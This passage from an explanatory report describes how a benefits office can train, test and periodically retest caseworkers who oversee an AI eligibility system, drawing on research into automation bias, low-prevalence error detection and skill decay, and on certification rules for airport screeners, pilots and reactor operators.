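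These results come from 23 students using one simulated system, tested on the same day as the training, so they don't show how much a benefits caseworker would improve, or for how long. Errors are also rarer in the office. An eligibility system might be wrong in three of every 100 files, whereas the aid in the test failed in three of 14 faults. Bahner and colleagues note that people become especially complacent with consistently reliable systems. A caseworker who handles 20 files a day would see about three wrong recommendations in a five-day week, which gives her little reason to stay alert and few chances to learn from errors on the job. Practice files are therefore more useful to her, but it is also less certain that what she learns from them will last through months of correct recommendations.

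### Feedback on one's own errors

Practice may not help much if people never find out what they missed. Of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis in the spacecraft experiment, one in five had looked at every reading that could have proved it wrong. Telling these students to check more carefully would be useless. They needed someone to point out the reading that contradicted the diagnosis and explain why.

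The medical students' experience suggests the same. Those whom the chatbot misled could not tell from their own impressions that this had happened, and would presumably have been just as confident with the next patient. Hayden and colleagues recommend combining teaching about AI's limits with practice on cases, followed by a faculty-led discussion. This is sensible, but they did not test whether the discussion makes students better at resisting bad suggestions.

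The evidence for feedback is indirect. The students who experienced missing alarms in training received feedback on the faults they had overlooked, which may account for much of their later success. But the researchers used the feedback to make sure that the students noticed the failures, and did not compare practice with feedback to practice alone. Without that comparison, an office cannot know how much of its training budget to spend on feedback.

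Practice files have an advantage over ordinary work as a source of feedback because the office knows the right answer to each one. If the caseworker learns about her mistakes only from successful appeals, which rarely reveal underpayments, she could conclude that her approvals are reliable when no one has checked them. Feedback should also cover the correct recommendations she rejected. If she hears only about errors she missed, she can most easily improve her record by objecting to more files, whether or not anything is wrong with them.

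### Selecting able people

An office can also choose its overseers by ability instead of trying to bring everyone to the same level. Some evidence supports choosing them by experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, dangerous bulges in blood vessels, in 20 brain scans with and without AI. Some of the AI's findings were false. Inexperienced readers rated the scans with these false findings as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the count fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19.

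The very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment were much less resistant to wrong advice. They did better than their junior colleagues, but wrong suggestions still cut their share of correct ratings almost in half. The two experiments used different types of images and advice, and the aneurysm study had only a few readers at each level. Experience seems to help, but the office can't rely on it to protect a caseworker from wrong advice.

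People who do a task best alone may lose the most from a system's help. Roy and colleagues summarise a study by Povyakalo and colleagues of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. The software raised the share of cancers found by 1.6 percentage points among the readers who were worst at distinguishing cancer from healthy tissue, but lowered it by 14.5 points among the six best readers. Weaker readers have more to gain from the software's correct marks, and using the software can lead stronger readers to abandon a correct judgement. If the same happened in the benefits office, the caseworkers who calculate benefits most accurately by hand would not necessarily be the best overseers. The office would have to see how they perform with the recommendation on the screen.

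Police officers who confirm face matches are good candidates for selection by ability, because employers have long assumed that training gives people this skill. *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?* (Towler, Kemp and colleagues, 2019) reviewed eleven courses for staff of police forces, passport offices, border agencies and similar bodies around the world. Every course taught basic facial anatomy and a method of comparing faces feature by feature. Unlike a general course on AI, these courses are specific to the job, and the decisions that depend on them affect criminal investigations and national security. Yet agencies had been sending their staff on them without evidence that they made anyone more accurate. A police force that selects officers by how accurately they match faces, under conditions like those of the job, does not have to assume that such a course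 works.

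## How to test oversight skill in practice

A benefits office has to find out which caseworkers can oversee its eligibility system, regardless of whether it trains them or selects them by ability. It can collect training records and job descriptions, or it can give caseworkers some wrong recommendations and count how many they catch.

### Checklists and experiments

Langer and colleagues describe a range of tests for compliance with Article 14 of the AI Act. At one end, an auditor uses a checklist to confirm, for example, that the overseer has received adequate training and that a stop button exists. At the other end, overseers monitor a system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override accurately.

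Checklists take little effort and work well for anything an auditor can see, such as the stop button, but they are much weaker for testing skills. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into numbered questions, including how the organisation trains overseers to interpret outputs correctly. The benefits office could truthfully answer by describing its one-hour course, and the auditor still would not know whether anyone who took it can spot another woman's wages in a file. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests a better item, training that includes cases known to be wrong, but ticking that item does not show that the overseer recognised those cases.

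Experiments measure effectiveness directly but require research expertise. Langer and colleagues warn that findings may not transfer from one setting to another, and leave open whether an organisation should repeat the experiment after every software update or change of staff. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial tasks and indirect measures, so published results may be a poor guide to real offices.

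The benefits office has an easier problem than the researchers because it only needs to know whether its own caseworkers can find its own system's errors, not which course or screen design works best in general. Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, using an experiment where a checklist leaves doubt. For the caseworker, this could mean a checklist for the controls on her screen and a practical test of her skill.

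### Choosing the errors and the files

The office starts by listing the system's known failures. The provider's instructions should describe some of them, and the office can find others in successful appeals, caseworkers' complaints and the analyst's reports. Each failure needs several practice files. The test also needs plenty of correct recommendations, so that no one can pass by objecting to everything. The table shows one possible test with 160 invented applicants.

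| Kind of file | Number | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusal based on another person's wages | 16 | Rejects it and points out the wrong employer or address |
| Amount too low because a fact appears only in a letter | 12 | Changes the amount and cites the letter |
| Benefit period starts on the wrong date | 8 | Corrects the date from the employer's letter |
| An error that the training did not cover | 4 | Rejects the recommendation or refers the file, with a reason |
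| Correct recommendation in an ordinary file | 90 | Confirms it |
| Correct recommendation that looks odd | 30 | Confirms it, after checking if necessary |

An odd but correct file might describe an applicant who really did have two employers in the same month. The test includes the four unfamiliar errors because people who have experienced one kind of failure may still trust the rest of the system, as the spacecraft experiment showed.

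The office then needs reliable answers. Laboratory staff in the United States who examine cervical smears take regular proficiency tests. According to *Digital Imaging in Cytopathology*, the College of American Pathologists has at least three referees check each reference slide, and at least 20 participants then try it out. The trial is useful because cases with the same correct answer can differ greatly in difficulty. *Scientific issues related to the cytology proficiency testing regulations* describes a workshop in which participants gave the reference answer 66.7% of the time for one slide, but 92% and 94% of the time for two others with the same reference answer.

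A benefits office can ask three experienced colleagues to decide each file separately and keep the files on which they agree. They should also check the recommendations meant to be correct, since a file adapted from the archive may contain an error that nobody found. Few offices could test every file on 20 caseworkers, but several offices that use the same system could do so together.

Writing that much realistic material is feasible. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) created 770 difficult but realistic multiple-choice questions to measure how a chatbot's suggestions affect the accuracy of caseworkers at non-profit organisations. Such questions are easier to mark than files, but they state the issue to be decided and list the right answer among the options. In the file with the disabled brother, the hard part is noticing that there is an issue to decide.

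### Running and scoring the test

The caseworker should use a copy of the real system, with its usual screen and her usual four minutes per file. A printed version with the wage record next to the application would spare her part of the work she normally does. At this pace, the 160 files take ten hours and 40 minutes, which the office can divide into four sessions. Testing ten caseworkers would take about 107 hours, slightly more than the 100 hours a staff of 100 would spend on the one-hour course.

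Caseworkers should know that some recommendations are wrong, but not how many. The office should also use its normal answer form, without adding a question about whether they noticed a mistake. Roy and colleagues took this precaution when they gave false medical findings to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps). Their answer form didn't ask about conflicts with the finding, because the question could have prompted an agent to report one.

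The main scores are the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. Effort, confidence and speed are poor substitutes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw the work of AI agents. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but often did not obtain the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more defects on some tasks than on others. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that a new screen design helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully affect their accuracy.

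The office should also mark the reasons that caseworkers give. A caseworker who rejects the refusal of the warehouse worker's application because "the applicant seems honest" has reached the right result by luck, and may miss the same error when the applicant is less sympathetic. The office could count an error as caught only if the caseworker's reason, or the document she requests, would lead to the correction.

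### A drill for stopping the system

Individual files do not show how staff respond to a fault that affects many applicants, so the office needs a separate drill. *Keeping an Eye on AI* treats taking over from a failing system as one form of effective oversight, alongside detecting errors. In a drill, the caseworker might receive five files in one morning in which the system has applied last year's income limit. As well as correcting all five, she should report the pattern to the team leader with the file numbers. The office can record how many files she handles before reporting it.

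The head of the office then decides whether to halt the copy of the system. Staff have to find the applications already in progress, hold back letters waiting to go out, and decide urgent cases by hand. The drill can reveal problems that individual scores would miss. *Keeping an Eye on AI* analysed oversight of a hiring system and found a risk that it would become unclear which of two designated overseers was responsible. In the benefits office, the caseworker may assume that the analyst has already seen the pattern, while the analyst is waiting for the weekly figures.

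### Feedback and retraining

After the last session, an experienced colleague should go through the results with the caseworker, including any correct recommendations she rejected. If she fails, the office needs to find out why before it retrains her. It can give her some new files and ask for her own answer before showing her the system's recommendation, as in the experiments on reliance. If she calculates the right amount and then switches to the system's wrong one, she is deferring to the system. If she is wrong from the start, she may need a lesson in benefits law or reading wage records.

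If an overseer fails the first test, a colleague can confirm her decisions until she passes. The second test needs new files and should come after retraining, because someone who simply keeps trying may eventually pass by luck.

### Why short tests mislead

Suppose the office uses only ten seeded errors, and caseworkers must catch at least nine to pass. A caseworker who catches 70% of errors in the long run should fail, but she has about a 12% chance of catching exactly nine (10 × 0.7⁹ × 0.3) and about a 3% chance of catching all ten (0.7¹⁰), so she passes about 15% of the time. A colleague who catches 90% of errors should pass, but by the same calculation she fails about 26% of the time.

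Changing the pass mark on a short test only exchanges one mistake for the other, whereas a longer test can reduce both.

| Seeded errors | Needed to pass | Someone who catches 70% passes | Someone who catches 90% fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 15% | 26% |
| 10 | 8 | 38% | 7% |
| 20 | 17 | 11% | 13% |
| 40 | 36 | 0.3% | 37% |
| 40 | 33 | 6% | 4% |

The row with a pass mark of 36 out of 40 shows that making the test longer is not enough on its own. If the office wants to pass people who catch 90% of errors, it has to set the pass mark below 90%, or many of them will fail by chance.

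Allowing retakes makes a short test even less reliable. Someone who catches 70% of errors and doesn't improve between attempts has a 38% chance of passing the ten-error test at least once in three tries.

Even 40 errors leave considerable uncertainty. A caseworker who catches 34 of them scores 85%, but the 95% confidence interval for her true detection rate runs from about 71% to 93%. The office can be fairly sure that she catches most errors of this kind, but not that she is better at catching them than a colleague who caught 31.

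An office can save time by stopping the test early when the result is clear. After 20 seeded errors, it could pass anyone who has caught at least 19 and fail anyone who has caught 13 or fewer. About 39% of people who catch 90% of errors would pass at this point, and about 39% of those who catch 70% would fail. The chance of a wrong early decision would be below 1% for either group.

These calculations assume that errors are equally difficult and independent. But a caseworker could score 34 out of 40 by missing half of the 12 underpayments and nothing else, so the office should also look at the results for each kind of error.

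If a small office can't run long tests, it can have ten caseworkers each review ten seeded errors. Their 100 judgements give a useful estimate of how well the group performs, but they don't reliably show who needs more training.

### Setting the pass mark

*Implementation of p16/Ki67 dual stain cytology in a Danish routine screening laboratory* describes how two technicians learned to read a new type of slide. They first took an exam with 40 slides and a pass mark of 90%. The manufacturer then recommended that they agree with an expert on at least 90% of 50 random patient slides. Testing people first on prepared cases and then on real ones would also work well in a benefits office. Overall agreement would be a poor measure there, because a caseworker who approves everything would easily reach 90%.

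A better pass mark depends on the harm that each kind of mistake does. If *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *d* the detection rate, *f* the false-alarm rate, *M* the harm of a missed error and *F* the harm of a false alarm, the expected harm per file is:

*e* × (1 − *d*) × *M* + (1 − *e*) × *f* × *F*

For example, suppose that 30 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. Anna catches 90% of errors and objects to 20% of correct recommendations, so she misses 3 errors and makes 194 unnecessary objections. Ben catches 80% and objects to 5%, so he misses 6 errors and makes about 49 unnecessary objections. Anna is the better overseer if one missed error does more harm than about 48 unnecessary objections. That is plausible if objecting only means asking for another payslip, but not if it means reversing the recommendation.

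Managers should not leave caseworkers to weigh these harms alone. Nobody can measure the harms precisely, but to assign even rough values, the office must state how many document requests it would accept to prevent one wrongful refusal. It can then set a maximum false-alarm rate. With 9,700 correct recommendations a year, a limit of 15% would allow 1,455 unnecessary objections, which may be more than the office has the staff to handle.

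Suppose the office wants its overseers to catch at least 80% of errors. With a pass mark of 33 out of 40, someone who catches exactly 80% passes about 44% of the time. Whether to raise the mark depends on whether it is worse to fail a capable caseworker or to pass a weak one. Failing a capable caseworker leads to some extra training. Passing one who catches 70% of errors instead of 90% means six more missed errors for every 1,000 files, so a fairly strict mark is reasonable when missed errors have serious consequences.

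If the office also set a strict mark for each type of error, it would fail a large share of capable people. For example, the test has only 16 wrong refusals based on someone else's wages. With a mark of 14, a caseworker who catches 90% of these errors would fail about 21% of the time, and the marks for other errors would add more failures. The office could set one separate minimum, for the most harmful error, and use the other results to decide what to retrain.

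The office should set its pass marks before anyone takes the test, so that it cannot adjust them to fit the results. The ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK data protection regulator, calls for a similar plan when people check an AI system's accuracy. The plan should state the sampling method and size, the target accuracy and the acceptable tolerance.

### When errors are rare

One in four recommendations in the practice test is wrong, compared with perhaps three in 100 in daily work. The test therefore probably overestimates what share of errors people will catch there, because people miss rare things more often. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants searched a series of images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when one image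 in 100 did. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one, but their sensitivity did not change significantly. Professionals and novices did not differ significantly. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, possibly because weaker results went unpublished, so the true effect may be smaller than estimated.

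In signal detection terms, the caseworker's skill stays the same while her threshold for objecting rises. Suppose she catches 85% of errors in the test and objects to 10% of correct recommendations. If her threshold rises by half a standard deviation at her desk, she will catch only about 70% of errors and object to about 4% of correct recommendations. Her d′, which measures her skill, is about 2.3 in both situations. A pass in the test would overstate how well she protects applicants.

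The shift may be smaller in benefits work, where the caseworker reads documents instead of searching images and seldom learns whether she was right. In the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, the shift was larger when participants received feedback after every image, probably because they came to expect nothing after being told repeatedly that nothing was there. The researchers therefore suspect that laboratory studies with such feedback overstate the shift in many workplaces. This is also a reason to save feedback until the end of a test session, although the evidence on delayed feedback comes from a single publication.

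Getting people to notice rare targets more often is difficult. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven measures that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and searching in pairs. The only one that worked was placing short bursts of frequent targets with feedback among longer periods of rare targets without feedback. It also increased false alarms, so a practice session with many errors might only temporarily lower the caseworker's threshold for flagging errors, like a general warning.

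The office can estimate the shift for its team by adding a long series of files with a realistic error rate. Suppose ten caseworkers each review 100 files, three of which have wrong recommendations. Three judgements of wrong recommendations per person are too few to assess any individual, but the team's combined 30 could reveal a large drop from its results in the main test.

### Effort and familiar files

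Caseworkers may also try harder when they know they are being tested, so a failure is more informative than a pass. Someone who misses a third of the errors while doing her best is unlikely to do better on a busy afternoon, unless nerves or an unfamiliar test procedure caused the misses. An unscored practice session beforehand can make those problems less likely.

To learn how caseworkers perform in ordinary work, the office can have a second caseworker decide a random sample of completed files without seeing the first decision. This method deceives nobody, but it is slow. If 3% of recommendations are wrong, the office has to review about 1,300 files to find 40 errors.

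Staff will also talk about the test. Telling each other that the system confuses people who share a name spreads useful knowledge. But if they reveal that the file about the plumber is a wrong refusal, their scores will rise without any improvement in their work. The office can prevent much of this score inflation by changing names, sums and documents in the next version, and by making some of the wrong recommendations correct.

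Waiting between tests may help people forget individual files. In a trial of diagnostic software, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had pathologists review the same cases with and without AI, four weeks apart (*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*). But waiting does not stop colleagues from sharing answers, so new files are safer. They should be about as difficult as the old ones, or a better score may only reflect an easier test.

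### When experts disagree

Keeping only files on which experts agree makes the test fairer but less like the job. Without AI, the eight pathologists in the trial by Guo and colleagues agreed only moderately, scoring 0.55 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Benefits work has similar disputes. In *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025), an applicant for SNAP, the US food assistance programme, asks whether a caseworker would treat money lent by a relative as a loan or as unearned income. Participants reported that caseworkers interpret such rules inconsistently.

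A caseworker can lose marks for a defensible decision if the test includes a disputed file like this, but without such files her detection rate applies only to clear errors. A reasonable compromise is to use clear files for the detection rate and disputed ones to assess reasoning. The caseworker would do well on the family loan if she identified the relevant rule, noted what was missing from the file and referred the case to the team leader. The office might also realise it needs a written rule on family loans, which would make similar files clear in the next test.

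The experts should set the reference answers without seeing the system's recommendations, because they could otherwise agree by all following the same wrong recommendation. With AI assistance, the pathologists' agreement rose to 0.76. Much of that increase probably came from more correct answers, since their accuracy also rose from 83.2% to 91.7%.

### Covert tests in live work

The most realistic test would be to add files with deliberate errors to the caseworker's daily queue without telling her which ones they are. Airports do something similar with fictional threat images. The ICO suggests "mystery shopping" exercises, in which an organisation gives reviewers misleading information to check that their input is meaningful.

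An office must never test caseworkers by changing a real applicant's recommendation. If the caseworker missed the change, the applicant could lose her benefit. The test files should therefore concern invented applicants, and the software should block any payment, letter or external database search for them. The office also has to remove these files from its refusal statistics and from any data the provider uses to update the system. Someone must be ready to reply if the caseworker asks an invented applicant for a payslip.

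Real applicants can still suffer indirectly. Each seeded file takes a few minutes that staff could have spent on a real one. A caseworker may also mistake a real applicant's unusual file for a test and handle it carelessly. Seeded files should therefore be rare, and staff should know that they must treat every file as real.

Caseworkers' test results are personal data, so under EU data protection law the office needs a legal basis for collecting them and normally has to tell staff what it collects and why. Completely secret testing is hard to justify when an open practical test could provide much of the same information. National labour law may add conditions. In Germany, for example, staff representatives have a say over technical systems that monitor employees' performance.

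Keeping only the timing secret is more defensible. Before starting, the office would tell staff and their representatives that seeded files will appear, roughly how often, who will see the results and what will happen after a miss. One file a week would give each caseworker about 40 seeded errors in a year, enough for a useful estimate of their performance under normal conditions. If people expect punishment for every miss, they will probably object to correct recommendations more often to protect themselves, so the office should use the results for coaching.

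An office whose main aim is to catch more errors may do better with a second reviewer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding test images to a screener's work did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen every image.

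## How often overseers need retraining and retesting

A caseworker who passes a practical test in March may be less able to oversee the system by the next winter. She may have forgotten some of her training, the provider may have changed the system, and months of confirming correct recommendations may have weakened her judgement. Article 26(2) of the AI Act sets no interval for rechecking overseers, so the benefits office has to work out its own.

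### How quickly unused skills fade

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 178 results from studies that tested people straight after they learned a skill and again after a period without practice. On average, performance fell by about 0.95 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal curve, the average person did worse on the second test than about 83% of people did on the first.

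Skill at mental tasks faded more than skill at physical ones (1.15 against 0.75 standard deviations), and accuracy faded more than speed (1.00 against 0.32). The two results overlap, because nearly nine in ten of the mental tasks measured accuracy. Both suggest that the caseworker's skill is the kind that fades easily.

The analysis is much less useful for choosing an interval, because the losses do not grow steadily with time. They were about 1.0 standard deviations within the first week, 0.65 after one to three months, 1.4 after three to six months and 1.3 after more than a year. The last figure comes from only three results, and the studies at each interval used different tasks. Arthur and colleagues also misread their own statistic when they conclude that people performed at less than 92% of their earlier level after a year. The figure they use, a loss of 1.4, means the average person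 scored below about 92% of people tested straight after training, which is a much larger decline.

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a newer meta-analysis of 457 reports, estimates that people who didn't use their skills lost half of their gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half of their gains in speed after about 13. These estimates are for skills with a physical component, so they may not apply to reading and comparing documents. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, which covers training closer to that in ordinary workplaces, found a smaller average loss of 0.38 standard deviations and no clear linear relationship between the loss and the length of the gap.

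The caseworker reviews files every day, but she uses some of her skills very rarely. At 20 files a day, an error that affects one file in 2,000 reaches her about once every 20 weeks. If she misses it, she probably never finds out, and she goes about nine months without practice at spotting it. That skill will fade, even though her daily work keeps her good at reading ordinary payslips.

### When the system or its data change

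A caseworker's training can go out of date even if she remembers all of it. Suppose the provider fixes the fault that added other people's wages to a file, but the new version starts to misread the end dates of temporary contracts. She keeps comparing employers' names, which are now nearly always right, and doesn't check the dates. Practising on the old files would make this worse.

The system's errors can also change without an update. The tax authority may alter the format of its wage records. If a large factory closes, the office may receive hundreds of applications involving redundancy payments, which the system has rarely processed. A change in benefits law also changes the errors if the provider takes a month to adapt the software.

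Even an improvement to the system can make oversight harder. If the share of wrong recommendations falls from 3% to 1%, the caseworker gets one wrong recommendation a week instead of three. When errors are rare, people tend to want more evidence before objecting, so she may catch a smaller share of them. Applicants as a group are still better off, but the office can no longer rely on her old test result.

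Retesting at fixed intervals works poorly when the system changes between tests. If an office retested every January and installed a new version in February, its overseers would spend eleven months overseeing a version they hadn't been tested on. Langer and colleagues also ask whether evidence of non-compliance should trigger a new assessment.

### Whether using AI erodes the skill to check it

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate, a common measure of a doctor's performance, is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

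*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The AI marked suspicious areas on the doctor's screen, and the centres switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in about the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors were very experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

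The doctors' adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower than before. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an earlier experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they used AI.

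The design was observational, so something other than AI could have caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity for other patients, and the number of examinations in the study nearly doubled from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have spent less time looking during each examination, but the researchers had no data on this. Patients were also slightly younger in the second period, and although the researchers adjusted for age, they could not adjust for every difference. The largest drops came at the centres with the highest initial rates, where some decline towards the average would be normal even without AI.

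Another of the study's figures is a reason for caution. In the second period, doctors who had the AI switched on found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI before it was introduced. Randomised trials suggest that such systems raise the rate by about eight percentage points. Perhaps the simplest explanation is that patients in the second period had fewer adenomas, or that busier doctors missed more with or without AI. Budzyń and colleagues propose instead that the trials overstate the benefit of AI, because doctors who worked without AI in those trials may already have lost some skill.

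It is also unclear whether patients were worse off, because the number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination hardly changed.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue in a published reply, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, that doctors may have moved their attention to other parts of the examination that the AI does not help with. They regard this as harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent or wrong. The original researchers answered that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and called for rigorous trials. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a comment on research by Okumura and colleagues, by contrast, interprets the experience with AI in colonoscopy as a reassuring sign that doctors learn from it.

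Loss of skill is therefore a plausible risk, but not an established one. It would matter to the benefits office even though its caseworkers always have the system in front of them, because a caseworker has to work out roughly what a benefit should be to notice that the recommended amount is too low. If she stops doing that, she has no independent figure to compare with the system's. A colleague hired after the system arrived may never have learned to calculate a benefit by hand, whereas the experienced doctors in the Polish study had all learned to work without AI.

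Van de Sande and colleagues recommend periods of work with the AI switched off, and separate checks of performance with and without it. The office could run both checks with little extra work by hiding the AI's recommendation in ten of the files in each test. A year-to-year decline in a caseworker's unaided results would warn the office before her detection rate falls. The unaided results would also show whether she could keep deciding cases if the head of the office had to stop the system.

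### How screeners, reactor operators and pilots stay qualified

The table compares three safety jobs that have long required people to practise and pass tests repeatedly. The rules for airport screeners come from *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998*, whose current consolidated version dates from 1 January 2026. The rules for reactor operators come from Part 55 of the US nuclear regulations as they stood in 2025. The pilots' column shows the usual EU scheme, though regulators can approve departures from it.

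| | EU screeners who read X-ray images | US reactor operators | EU airline pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular practice | At least 6 hours of image training and testing every six months, or fictional threat images on the job | A continuous retraining programme of up to 24 months, and at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter | Three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days |
| Formal tests | Recertification at least every three years | A written examination in each programme and an operating test every year | A check every six months, normally in a simulator, and a check on an ordinary flight every year |
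| After a failure or lapse | Loss of the right to screen if they do not pass in time | Possible extra training and proof of it after a failed test, and 40 hours of supervised shift work after too few shifts | No passenger flights until they pass the check or make up the landings |

The screeners' rules became stricter in 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025) requires certification to confirm that a person has completed the training and has the necessary competencies "to an acceptable level". Recertification includes a knowledge test or interview, and either a practical test or an evaluation of the screener's performance at work. People who operate X-ray equipment must also interpret a standardised set of images of varying difficulty. A screener who does not pass within a reasonable time, normally no more than three months, loses the right to do the work.

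The amended rules also restrict who may give the test. A training institute that certifies screeners must be independent of the companies that employ them and of the instructors who trained them. Instructors may carry out the practical part of the test, but only if the authority approves the procedure, evaluates the results and regularly checks the quality. An employer that is short of staff has a reason to pass weak candidates, and a benefits office with a backlog would too.

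Reactor operators and pilots practise on simulators because they may never meet a serious emergency at work. An operator can rehearse a loss of cooling water as often as necessary. Pilots also undergo a check on an ordinary flight, which can reveal careless habits that they would suppress in the simulator. Under the rules about recent experience, which use a period of 90 days for pilots and a calendar quarter for operators, an absence is a reason for extra preparation even if the person has never failed a test.

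### Fictional threat images

Most screeners rarely or never see a real bomb, so airports use software to show them false ones during live work. The software can add a weapon to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, or show a complete image of an invented bag. The screener does not know in advance that the threat is false. After the screener responds or fails to respond, a message reveals that it was fictional, and staff can look at the real image of the passenger's bag again.

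Screeners can do their recurrent training this way instead of six hours in a classroom or at a training computer. The library must contain at least 6,000 images, and screeners must spend at least a third of their working hours on equipment that uses them. For pictures of complete invented bags, the system and the library must make it reasonably unlikely that a screener sees the same picture twice within 12 months.

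With this arrangement, screeners meet threats more often, which should help keep them from expecting to find nothing. They also get feedback on their misses, which real work rarely provides, and their employer gets a continuous record of performance instead of one result every three years.

A benefits office that places seeded errors in live work, with the safeguards such testing needs, could use them in the same way. With about 40 seeded errors a year for each caseworker, the results could replace much of the yearly test. But they would give only the detection rate. To estimate false alarms, the office would also have to seed correct recommendations or have a colleague review a sample of each caseworker's objections. Invented applicants also take far more work to produce than images, because each one needs a consistent set of payslips, dates and letters, while the same picture of a knife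 can be used in thousands of bags.

### Where the comparison with AI overseers holds

The caseworker shares three difficulties with people in these licensed jobs. Errors are rare, so ordinary work provides little practice. A missed error can do serious harm, though a caseworker's usually affects one household rather than a planeload of passengers. They all work with machines that are right nearly all the time. Aviation authorities are still learning how automation affects people's attention. The European Civil Aviation Conference's *Training Task Force addresses emerging training challenges and sets 2026 priorities* (2026) describes a meeting where members considered research into possible side effects of errors by automated alarms and discussed how screeners adapt to new technology.

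The comparison with airport screening is weakest where there is no agreed right answer. Whether a bag contains a gun is a matter of fact, but two experienced caseworkers can disagree on whether an applicant had a good reason to resign. The office can retest caseworkers on mismatched wages as strictly as an airport tests its screeners, but for disputed cases, a yearly discussion of difficult files would probably do more good than a pass mark.

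Airports also use fairly similar machines that meet common standards, so one library of images can serve many employers. National laboratories even test detection software together under a common European process, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026) postponed a deadline for new algorithms because those tests were not finished. Two benefits offices, by contrast, may use systems with quite different faults, so a file that tests one office's caseworkers well may be pointless in the other.

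No public body licenses AI overseers, so nobody outside the deployer sets the standard, checks the examiner or takes an incompetent overseer off the work. The deployer has to remove the overseer itself, which is hardest when it is short of staff. Many deployers are also far smaller than an airline. A recruitment agency with one overseer has nobody else to write the test, mark it or do the work while the overseer retrains.

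The office can copy the structure of the three schemes, which combine frequent practice with a less frequent formal test and require extra steps after an absence. Their intervals range from six months to three years, so there is no single number to copy.

### A retesting rule for the caseworker

The rule below applies that structure to the benefits office and adds triggers for changes that occur between scheduled dates. The numbers are judgements, and another office could reasonably choose different ones.

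| Occasion | What the office does |
|---|---|
| Every six months | A two-hour practice session with feedback |
| Every 12 months | The full practical test, with ten extra files that show no recommendation |
| An update to the system, its data or the benefits rules | A short test on the files that the change affects |
| A new type of case | Training and a short test on that type |
| An absence of three months or more | A short test, and a colleague confirms her decisions until she passes |
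| A serious or repeated error | A similar practice file for every caseworker |
| Two or fewer objections in 400 files | An inquiry into the reason, and a test if nothing else explains it |

A rough calculation supports the practice session. Suppose training raised the caseworker's detection rate from 50% to 70%, and this gain fades as fast as accuracy does in the 2025 meta-analysis. Without practice, her detection rate would fall to about 52% after a year and average about 61% over that year. A session after six months that fully restored her skill would raise the average to about 65%. She receives roughly 130 wrong recommendations a year, so the two-hour session would help her catch about six more of them. The true benefit is probably smaller, since she uses most of the skill every day. Catching even two more errors a year would justify the time if they were wrongful refusals.

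The full test takes almost 11 hours, so holding it twice a year would be hard to justify without a sign of a problem. Testing once a year limits how long a decline can go unnoticed. Both the practice and the test should use the caseworker's normal screen. In the meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, people's performance fell by about 0.94 standard deviations when they were tested under the same conditions in which they had learned, and by 2.07 when the conditions differed, though the second figure is based on only four results.

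The size of the test after an update should depend on what changed. A new colour scheme may need no test, but a new source of wage records needs one before caseworkers rely on the new version. The office's contract should require the provider to announce changes in advance and describe their likely effect on errors. The provider could also supply practice files for each update, because all its customers need them. Some changes will still arrive unannounced, so the analyst who follows the weekly refusal figures should be able to call for a test when the figures change without an obvious reason.

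When overseers take on a new type of case, they need to be tested only on that type. If the office takes over applications from people who worked abroad, a caseworker who already reads domestic payslips well doesn't need to be retested on them.

The three-month limit for absences resembles the rules for pilots and reactor operators. It should apply equally to illness, parental leave and temporary transfers, so that no one is singled out. If a caseworker who returns after six months has also missed an update, one short test can cover both the absence and the update.

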